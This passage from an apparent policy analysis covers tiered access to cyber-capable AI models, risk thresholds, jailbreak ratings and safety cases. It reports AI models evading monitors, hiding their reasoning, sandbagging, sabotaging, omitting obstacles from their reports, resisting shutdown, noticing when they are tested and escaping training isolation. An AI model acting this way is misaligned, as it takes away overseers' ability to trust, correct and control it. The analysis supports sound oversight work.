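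The developer can use documents to check who someone is, but not to establish what they will do next. It therefore has to turn the stated purpose into something observable, such as a list of machines, and compare the model's activity with that list. If the tester's account starts probing a different hospital, the developer can stop the session without working out why.

### A proposal with three tiers

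Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that a public body decide who gets access to every developer's models. The first tier is for deliberately limited models, which students and teachers can download and use anonymously. The second is for research and business, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as models get more capable. The third covers models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use these, the operator records every use, and nobody may publish the weights. The proposal also sets a capability ceiling above which nobody should build or run a system.

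Assessors place each system on four scales:

- **Capability.** They consider the computing power used in training, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities. The tests for dangerous abilities should count most at the boundary between the second and third tiers.
- **Autonomy.** This runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the third tier.
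- **Consequences in its field.** Biological design, aviation and the control of critical infrastructure call for a higher tier.
- **Use and safety.** The developer declares what the system is for and shows how safely it behaves.

The system then goes into the highest tier that any one scale indicates:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The flaw-finder has modest autonomy because it stops after a short demonstration. As a software development tool, it belongs in at least the second tier. If tests show that it helps attackers a great deal, it moves to the third, even if the developer calls it a repair tool. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the third tier simply by changing the product's description.

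Toh and Jain also explain why testing an open-weight model before release gives only weak evidence about the versions users later make from it. The developer tests one model, but users then retrain it, merge it with others and connect it to tools, producing new models that nobody has tested.

The highest-tier rule can be much too strict. The proposal puts any system for "operational deployment" in a high-consequence field, such as aviation, in at least the third tier. Read literally, that includes a weak program that helps an airline schedule maintenance. A system whose safeguards people can remove may also move up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. People can remove the safeguards from nearly all open-weight models, so this provision could also move up the harmless teaching models that the first tier is meant to keep open.

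It is also unclear whether the third tier stays fixed. If it means models "at or near the frontier", today's flaw-finding model will drop into the second tier within a year or two but still be just as useful to a gang. If it means a fixed level of danger, regulators face Toner's problem that cheaper computing lets more people reach that level every year.

Toh and Jain express the permitted breadth of access as a formula:

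B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}

In this model, breadth of access ranges from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads. The expected risk depends on the system's capability, autonomy and field, and on how much control the operator keeps. That control decreases as access widens and increases with the evidence of safety. The regulator chooses the widest access that keeps the expected risk within a set limit.

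Suppose the flaw-finder would cause £40 million of expected damage a year as a download, £5 million as a service for registered users and £600,000 as a service for vetted users. If the limit is £1 million a year, only vetted users may have it. The formula doesn't include benefits, so a model that caused the same damage but repaired ten times as many hospitals would get the same access unless the regulator changed the limit.

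Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. Their scheme therefore needs regulators in many countries to cooperate. Until they do, a single developer or regulator can best use it as a checklist. Companies made the choices described below for themselves.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

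In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally. It later offered one model under two levels of safeguards, with Claude Fable as the public version and Claude Mythos as the less restricted one. Anthropic's Glasswing programme also lets vetted users reach capabilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

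Unlike releasing a pair of versions, a limited preview gives outsiders no version of the model to attack, so they have to steal the weights or get into a partner's account. But the public can't use the model at all, even for harmless tasks such as translating a letter.

Releasing two versions gives everyone the harmless abilities immediately. The developer trains only one model and can make an ability available later by relaxing a safeguard. However, the public version still has the dangerous ability. Someone who gets past all of Fable's safeguards has roughly what a Mythos user has, so vetting Mythos users protects the public only to the extent that Fable's safeguards hold.

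### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's access programme for security workers, Daybreak, expanded in steps during 2026. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that only vetted companies and researchers could use the latest GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more permissive than the earlier version. CyberMaterial, a security news site, put the number of partners at about 30.

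That same week, OpenAI also limited access to a general-purpose model. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the US government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that OpenAI told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue is the ordinary tier for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and writing exploits (working attacks on particular flaws). Red's models require separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*. The first new model for Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Jungco's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) describes as a tool for advanced vulnerability research.

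Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports what share of requests for advanced security work each version answered in testing. The requests included chaining several exploits together and getting past login checks.

| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| The version for Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

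For this kind of work, a defender who passes the vetting for Blue gains half a percentage point. Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive tasks, which these requests did not cover.

The figures are also the closest available approximation to a rate of wrongful refusal. Blue refused 98% of the requests, but even if every request came from an honest penetration tester, those refusals would be correct under OpenAI's rules, because it expects such testers to apply for Red. Measuring wrongful refusal properly would require counting how often each tier refuses work it is supposed to allow, and how many qualified people fail to get into Red. Apparently nobody independent has published either number.

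### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model to a few Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI rated it Critical, one level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. International Business Times names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as early users and says all approved Red customers would get access over the following weeks.

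OpenAI's results are a reason for both interest and caution. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch, the Linux search cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,300 per flaw, which a criminal gang could afford.

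Outsiders have verified little of this, and accounts of the repairs differ. International Business Times reports OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to maintainers with proposed patches, while The Vanguard USA says the owners have patched everything.

Besides checking the customer's identity, OpenAI by default accepts requests only from networks it has approved. It also monitors for cyber misuse, checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has permission to do, and limits requests that could seriously harm essential services. These checks improve on a usage policy because a thief with a stolen password would also have to work from the victim's network and on the victim's projects.

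Vetting customers can't stop the model from going beyond an honest customer's instructions. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber acted outside its permitted scope in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. Even at the lower rate, this would still happen in about 700 of every million runs. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, since customers' networks differ from those in OpenAI's tests.

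Unlike Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Cyber has skills that the public version, GPT-6 Astra, lacks. It is Astra with special training, and OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Somebody who jailbreaks Astra therefore gets a weaker tool than a Red customer has. This protection is only partial, because Astra without its safeguards could already take over AISI's Zero Energy network.

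### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

Daybreak depends on OpenAI keeping the weights private. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it needed a different kind of rule. On 3 December 2026, it posted a summary of its systemic risk policy on its website. 刘 (2026) describes the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses the risk of its web and programming services separately from the risk of publishing weights, because the filters on its servers do not come with the downloaded weights. Any model it plans to publish must therefore be tested in all four areas without those filters.

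In each area, DeepSeek then assigns the model a level by comparing it with other companies' models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gives similar definitions and adds that DeepSeek considers releasing an L2 model in stages.

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
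| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best models that companies offer through controlled services | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models anywhere | Red-line analysis, approval, and a documented showing that the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin |

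DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk it will not accept, so they work as risk thresholds. DeepSeek will not release a model whose risk reaches one of them.

An ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve the publication of any model at L2 or above. Its members, who number at least seven and include a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management, safety, legal affairs, policy, model development, product and operations. It can invite outside experts when necessary.

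DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights because they help research, innovation, transparency and society's defences. Its policy is still a constraint, because it lets a committee stop the kind of release the company is known for. Testing the model without filters is also the right starting point, since that is the version people will download.

The levels depend on what other developers do. In an invented example, DeepSeek has a model that scores 60 on a test of cyber capability.

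| What has happened | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Level of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 70 | L2 |
| A rival publishes the weights of a stronger model | 65 | 70 | L1 |
| Closed developers withdraw their strongest models | 50 | 58 | L3 |

One reckless release by a rival moves the model from L2 to L1, where it no longer needs the committee's approval. DeepSeek's own releases have the same effect, since each L2 model it publishes may become the standard for the next one. This is the shifting baseline Williams and colleagues warned about. The safety assessments at L1 are the main protection against it, so they need limits that stay fixed regardless of what competitors release.

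The policy does become stricter when closed developers hold back, as the last row shows. But as long as open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, few will reach L3, and most restrictions will come from L2. It may also be hard to tell where L3 starts. DeepSeek, for example, can't run its own comparison with GPT-6 Cyber unless OpenAI admits it to Daybreak Red, which seems unlikely.

DeepSeek also considers a model's tendencies, because a model that can deceive people is less dangerous if it has no inclination to do so. This makes sense for DeepSeek's own service but is less reassuring for published weights, because users can retrain the model to have different tendencies. Tendencies are also hard to measure. Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026) reports a study from Fudan University in which models from DeepSeek and Meta could recognise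 that they were undergoing safety tests.

The same article describes an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI. The evaluation found that the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, although the model resisted shutdown in some cases. Concordia warned that malicious users with enough technical skill can get around the safeguards behind these improvements. To find out what such users could do, an evaluator would have to both remove the filters and retrain the model as those users would.

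DeepSeek promised not to review, change or veto Concordia's conclusions. A similar promise for L3 decisions would help, because the company records the safety margin internally and its own committee judges whether the margin is sufficient. 刘 says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep voluntary safety commitments that conflict with their commercial interests.

### Defenders without access

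Unequal access can leave the people who most need a tool without it. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a head start for vetted defenders is useful but points out that large companies can afford the contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software in those companies' products cannot. Attackers will eventually use similar models to attack that software.

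Some security researchers complained to TechCrunch that even members of Daybreak Blue are at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2% response rate supports their complaint for advanced work. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether open-weight models are capable enough to help attackers, and the estimates in the last section place these models four to seven months behind.

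OpenAI has responded partly by funding defenders. *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for them, and International Business Times says the programme subsidises government agencies and essential services with limited resources. OpenAI also told reporters that it is using significant computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. The $1 billion would pay for more than 800 projects that each cost as much as the Linux search.

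Free repairs address much of O'Shei's objection, because a volunteer who receives a correct patch does not need access to the model that wrote it. But the volunteer still has to check the patch, and OpenAI chooses which projects to help, so it may not prioritize a small program that only hospitals use.

### Power over who gets in

The company that runs a trusted access programme decides which security firms can sell the best audits and which countries' hospitals get help first. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to resist the concentration of power and says that AI laboratories alone should not make the key decisions about AI. OpenAI decides who is admitted to Daybreak Red, which looks like one of those decisions. The US government also gained some influence over access when it asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6, though this may reassure Americans more than people in other countries.

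*To get AI right, it should be a right*, a Semafor opinion piece setting out OpenAI's position, replies that everyone should have free, useful AI tools, but that this does not mean "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". That answer is reasonable for somebody who wants help with homework or a tax form, but it doesn't help a small security firm that is losing customers to a competitor with access to GPT-6 Cyber.

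Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies set the conditions of access, which would at least separate the decision from the developer's interest in sales. A company could move partway toward this on its own by publishing its admission criteria, giving reasons for rejections and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

### Errors in vetting

Vetting wrongly admits some applicants and wrongly rejects others. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use the flaw-finder and 20 of them are criminals. If the vetting stops 90% of the criminals and rejects 5% of the honest applicants, it admits two criminals and turns away 499 honest people. Stricter vetting that stopped 95% of the criminals but rejected 15% of the honest applicants would keep out one more criminal and about 1,000 more honest people.

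Under the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the stricter vetting is worthwhile only if that one criminal would do more harm than the 1,000 honest people would do good.

Stolen accounts may be a bigger problem than impostors. If thieves take over one in 1,000 admitted accounts each year, they get nine or ten, while criminals got two by applying. A developer in this position should spend less on longer application forms and more on account security, such as OpenAI's approved networks. Freelancers would find that requirement harder to meet because they work from many places and often have no company network to register.

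### Privacy

At every level of access between published weights and internal use, the developer can see some of what its users do. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists both "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five aims. The two conflict when a defender's work is confidential. A penetration tester's sessions describe how to break into a client's network, often before anyone has fixed the flaws, so attackers have a reason to steal the developer's logs.

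Daybreak customers can opt out of having OpenAI train models on their usage, according to CyberScoop, but that does not exempt them from monitoring. Clifford suggests that companies can study general patterns of misuse without staff reading any individual's data. This can reveal a new trick that many users are trying, but deciding whether one tester has gone beyond what their contract allows requires a person or program to look at what that tester did.

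A hospital whose patient records may not leave its building can't use such a service for work that involves those records. Its security staff would have to run a less capable open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody would monitor for misuse.

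## Deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough

Vetting, filters and monitoring always let some misuse through, so once a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer has to estimate the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it.

Suppose the flaw-finder reaches its developer's cyber threshold, and the developer will accept at most five extra hospital break-ins a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer trains the model to refuse suspicious requests, adds a filter on its outputs and assigns staff to watch for misuse. It then pays testers to try to get working attacks out of the model. They find that the model refuses 90% of attempts, that the filter blocks 90% of the rest, and that staff catch half of the remaining attackers in time. The developer expects gangs to make 2,000 attempts a year, and expects one in ten of the attacks they obtain to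 succeed against a real hospital. The residual risk is then:

2,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 break-in a year

This estimate is well below the limit, but any of the inputs could be wrong, so the developer applies a safety margin. It will approve the release only if the estimate stays at or below 2.5 break-ins a year, half the limit, under every assumption it finds plausible.

| Assumption | Break-ins per year | Within the limit of 5? | Within the margin of 2.5? |
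|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work as they did in testing | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| For one week, a published trick defeats both the refusals and the filter | 2.9 | Yes | No |
| The filter blocks only half of what the model fails to refuse | 5 | Just | No |

The last row is quite plausible, because a rewording that fools the model may fool the filter too. Testers therefore have to attack all the safeguards together. Speed also matters, because if the developer took a month instead of a week to block the trick in the second row, that trick alone would add about eight break-ins.

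Someone then has to approve or refuse the release. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees its decisions.

The last step is to write down when the approval expires. The flaw-finder's approval might end after six months, or earlier if a trick defeats the safeguards for more than a week or a new tool makes the model much stronger. OpenAI's rule is looser, since the company can re-evaluate a safety assessment if new data comes to light, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under a rule like that, the model stays on sale until somebody decides to act, whereas automatic expiry requires the developer to justify keeping it on sale.

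### How strong the safeguards are

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of attacks it stops. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, including classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) and stricter treatment of accounts that seem risky. Even so, a developer needs to know how many attempts the model will refuse, how many the developer will notice, and how soon it will act on them.

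If testers make 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. (With no successes in n attempts, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) But this is weak evidence about tricks that none of the testers thought of. Testers with more time, skill and knowledge of the safeguards therefore provide stronger evidence, even if they make fewer attempts.

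### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they help an attacker. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber misuse, so that companies could use the same terms to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

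| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models and tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for only one action or target | Without any redesign, it works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
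| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds them up to give a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

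Suppose the flaw-finder writes full-strength attacks on the hospitals' record-keeping program for anyone who claims to maintain it, and somebody posts this trick online. The trick would score 3 each for capability gain, deployment and discovery. If it worked only for that program, it would score 0 for scope. These scores would help the developer decide what to fix first, which a refusal rate alone can't do.

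The ratings are less useful for deciding whether to release the model. Each one covers a single jailbreak, so a developer with fifty minor jailbreaks would still have to work out their combined risk. The ratings also don't cover harm that a model does on its own initiative. And because capability gain is measured against what is already available, a jailbreak that scores 3 today may score 0 in two years if other models offer the same help freely. This makes sense for repairs, since there is little point in rushing to block something that attackers can get elsewhere. For release decisions, the drawback is that the score can fall even when the overall risk has not.

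### Safety cases

A developer needs to combine all this evidence into one conclusion. Companies in aviation and nuclear power often do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case must show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, where "safe enough" means not posing an unacceptable risk.

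A claim that the remaining risk is small enough must specify how the model will be released. For example, the flaw-finder's developer might be able to make a convincing case for offering the model to vetted users but have no case for publishing its weights.

A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, is examining a set of such claims at OpenAI. The main question is whether a model could secretly work against its developers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims:

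1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
4. If a model did attempt it, the reasoning behind the attempt would be detectable.

Setting out the argument this way makes its weak points easier to find. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because a model that can hide its reasoning could behave well in tests and misbehave unnoticed afterwards.

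OpenAI wrote in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". But OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

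*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against using safety cases to control the speed of AI development, partly because they may apply too late. Westover compares this to a driver who plans to brake just before a cliff and then finds that the brakes are weaker than expected. Even if a company never deployed a dangerous model, thieves could steal the new techniques it developed. Requiring a safety case before training continues, as OpenAI suggests, answers part of this objection but does not address stolen techniques.

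His other objection is harder to answer. He says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment under strong pressure to let companies continue, so a safety case could become a stamp of approval for a dangerous model. This is a serious danger if the company judges its own argument. Writing the arguments down is still worthwhile, because a company that has to decide anyway would otherwise make the same judgments without showing them to anybody. But the danger is a reason to refuse permission when the argument has a gap, which companies will find difficult.

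### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case so far of a company releasing a model after finding that it had reached the company's highest threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
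| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It declared Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It released Astra, without general access to the strongest cyber functions |

The two pauses in August had different causes. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The pause of 7 August resulted from OpenAI's conclusion about the threshold, which *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached the night before. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra wherever the model could act on its own, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the pause may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

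Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But it might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

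The Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few. OpenAI had to judge whether the model would do equally well on others, and it chose the more cautious answer, that it would.

OpenAI also relied on judgment when it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but this time the judgment favoured release. As in its written frameworks, it gave no probability for such harm, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it left a margin of safety.

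Some of the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI tested whether Astra would act like the model in the Hugging Face incident by giving it the hardest tasks from the same test, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in simulations of over 54,000 coding tasks.

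However, the same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI replies that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety rules less often than Sol.

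The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but the two findings are connected. If a model can hide bad behaviour, a low number of flags is weaker evidence that it behaves well. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes the related objection that figures from everyday tasks can't support broad claims about alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The tests with tempting targets are better evidence because they resemble a real failure, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it without being any safer in real use.

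The threshold led OpenAI to tighten isolation, increase monitoring and delay parts of Astra's development. It also limited customers' access to advanced cybersecurity work, which was at first open only to a small group of testers, with members of Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their systems. The monitoring could also interrupt harmless tasks, even for customers with no interest in security.

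But the threshold did not stop the release, which came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had promised to halt work on Critical models until it had specified safeguards for them. When the warning came, it wrote new controls and paused only the work that fell short of them. This may have been sensible, since some of the work that continued was safety testing. Still, the rule depended heavily on what counted as an adequate safeguard, and OpenAI wrote that definition during the emergency.

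### GPT-6.1 Astra and the reviews of November

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it again rated Critical in cybersecurity.

GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably Critical too, since the versions before and after it were. If so, the threshold required strong safeguards for all three models, but it does not explain why OpenAI shelved one and released the other two. That decision depended on whether OpenAI judged each model and its safeguards to be good enough. The refusal to release one model is useful evidence that this review is more than a formality.

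GPT-6.2 Astra was less clearly a safer choice than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted its refusals in response. thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting these problems openly but expects its chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value.

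On 18 November, OpenAI described how it manages risk at three stages:

- **Research.** OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.
- **Internal deployment.** Employees may connect a model to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring, according to IT之家.
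- **External deployment.** OpenAI also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of customers.

Reviewing a model at each stage lets OpenAI grant permissions gradually. A model might be safe enough to train in isolation but not safe enough to be given access to employees' messages. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow releases but increase its confidence in them.

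According to the description, OpenAI can use its central Control Room system to halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order. The delay before the order may matter more. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. Under those targets, a model could have acted for an hour before anyone ordered a stop. An automatic stop avoids this delay, but only for the events it is set up to detect.

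### Anthropic's determinations and its delayed training run

Anthropic has made similar decisions about chemical and biological weapons. In its 2026 system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models, it judged that the models had reached one of its chemical and biological thresholds but not the next, and it released them with safeguards.

Deciding that a model has not reached a threshold is often harder than deciding that it has. Testers can see what a model did if it breaks out of a protected browser, but when a model fails to help with a weapon, the cause could be poor testing or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of ability. A developer that already has safeguards for the lower level also has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't passed it, because the higher level may require better safeguards or a delay.

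OpenAI reached a comparable result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. thezvi reports that the model did slightly worse than before on tests for the High level and slightly better on tests for the Critical level. He doubts that the model is Critical but isn't confident, partly because it might be hiding what it can do. Both companies' determinations may be right, but a developer needs a margin for error when it concludes that a model hasn't reached a threshold. The closer the model comes to the higher threshold, the less the developer should rely on a difference of a few points in a test score.

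Anthropic has also delayed releases and training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic is withholding some newer models from general release until the classifiers that detect misuse improve.

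Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its protection against theft of the weights and the quality of its alignment work. The delay made headlines on 30 November, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's stock market filing of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new base model.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date, and because the run is due to start in January, nobody could know by early December how long the delay would last. The filing still makes the delay more credible, because false statements to investors carry legal risks, and Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic planned a delay, but much weaker evidence of how much the delay changed the company's progress. Anthropic kept releasing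 other products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can never reduce the risk to zero but can make it very small by choosing how to build AI. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gives no number for "very small", just as OpenAI gives none for "sufficiently minimize", so two people who agree with him could still disagree about almost every release.

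### Limits that apply before release

OpenAI's High threshold requires safeguards only before release. That timing makes sense if customers are the main danger, but OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. On 20 September, according to IT之家, a model in training used a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses to get around its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

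California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic question whether to train more capable models until safety methods improve, Business Standard reports, citing Axios.

A limit that applies only at release would not have prevented either of the two known incidents. A stricter capability threshold would not have been enough either, because OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Before that incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule still depends on an estimate of capability, but the threshold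 is low enough that a new frontier model should still meet it even if OpenAI moderately underestimates the model.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a waiting period that would apply to every substantially more capable model. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model, and could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary rule along these lines. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work.

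The hash would make annawang's version easier to check, because the auditor would know when each version's waiting period began. Anthropic's rule lets the company decide which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches objects to this.

Making employees wait before connecting a model to the company's code and messages would give testers time to find problems. But it would have done little to prevent the two known incidents, because one happened during testing and the other during training, and annawang's proposal would let testing and training continue during the wait. She exempts training because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Preventing such incidents requires isolation and monitoring from the start of training, whatever the developer believes the model can do.

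These measures slow research, including safety research. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delay, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. That order reduces the problem because safety work, which might justify continuing, can resume before the work that adds to the danger.

Monitoring during training will remain useful only if developers can still understand what their models are doing. The first shared threshold OpenAI has proposed for the industry concerns this ability. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the proposal would also require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra was harder still in some tests. If the trend continues, OpenAI's next model may be among the first to fail to meet the proposed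 standard.

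## Who sets the limit and who checks it

OpenAI set the threshold that GPT-6 Astra reached, decided that the model had reached it, judged the safeguards sufficient, and sold the model. Other developers work in much the same way. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues welcomed the announcement but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it, and what to do next.

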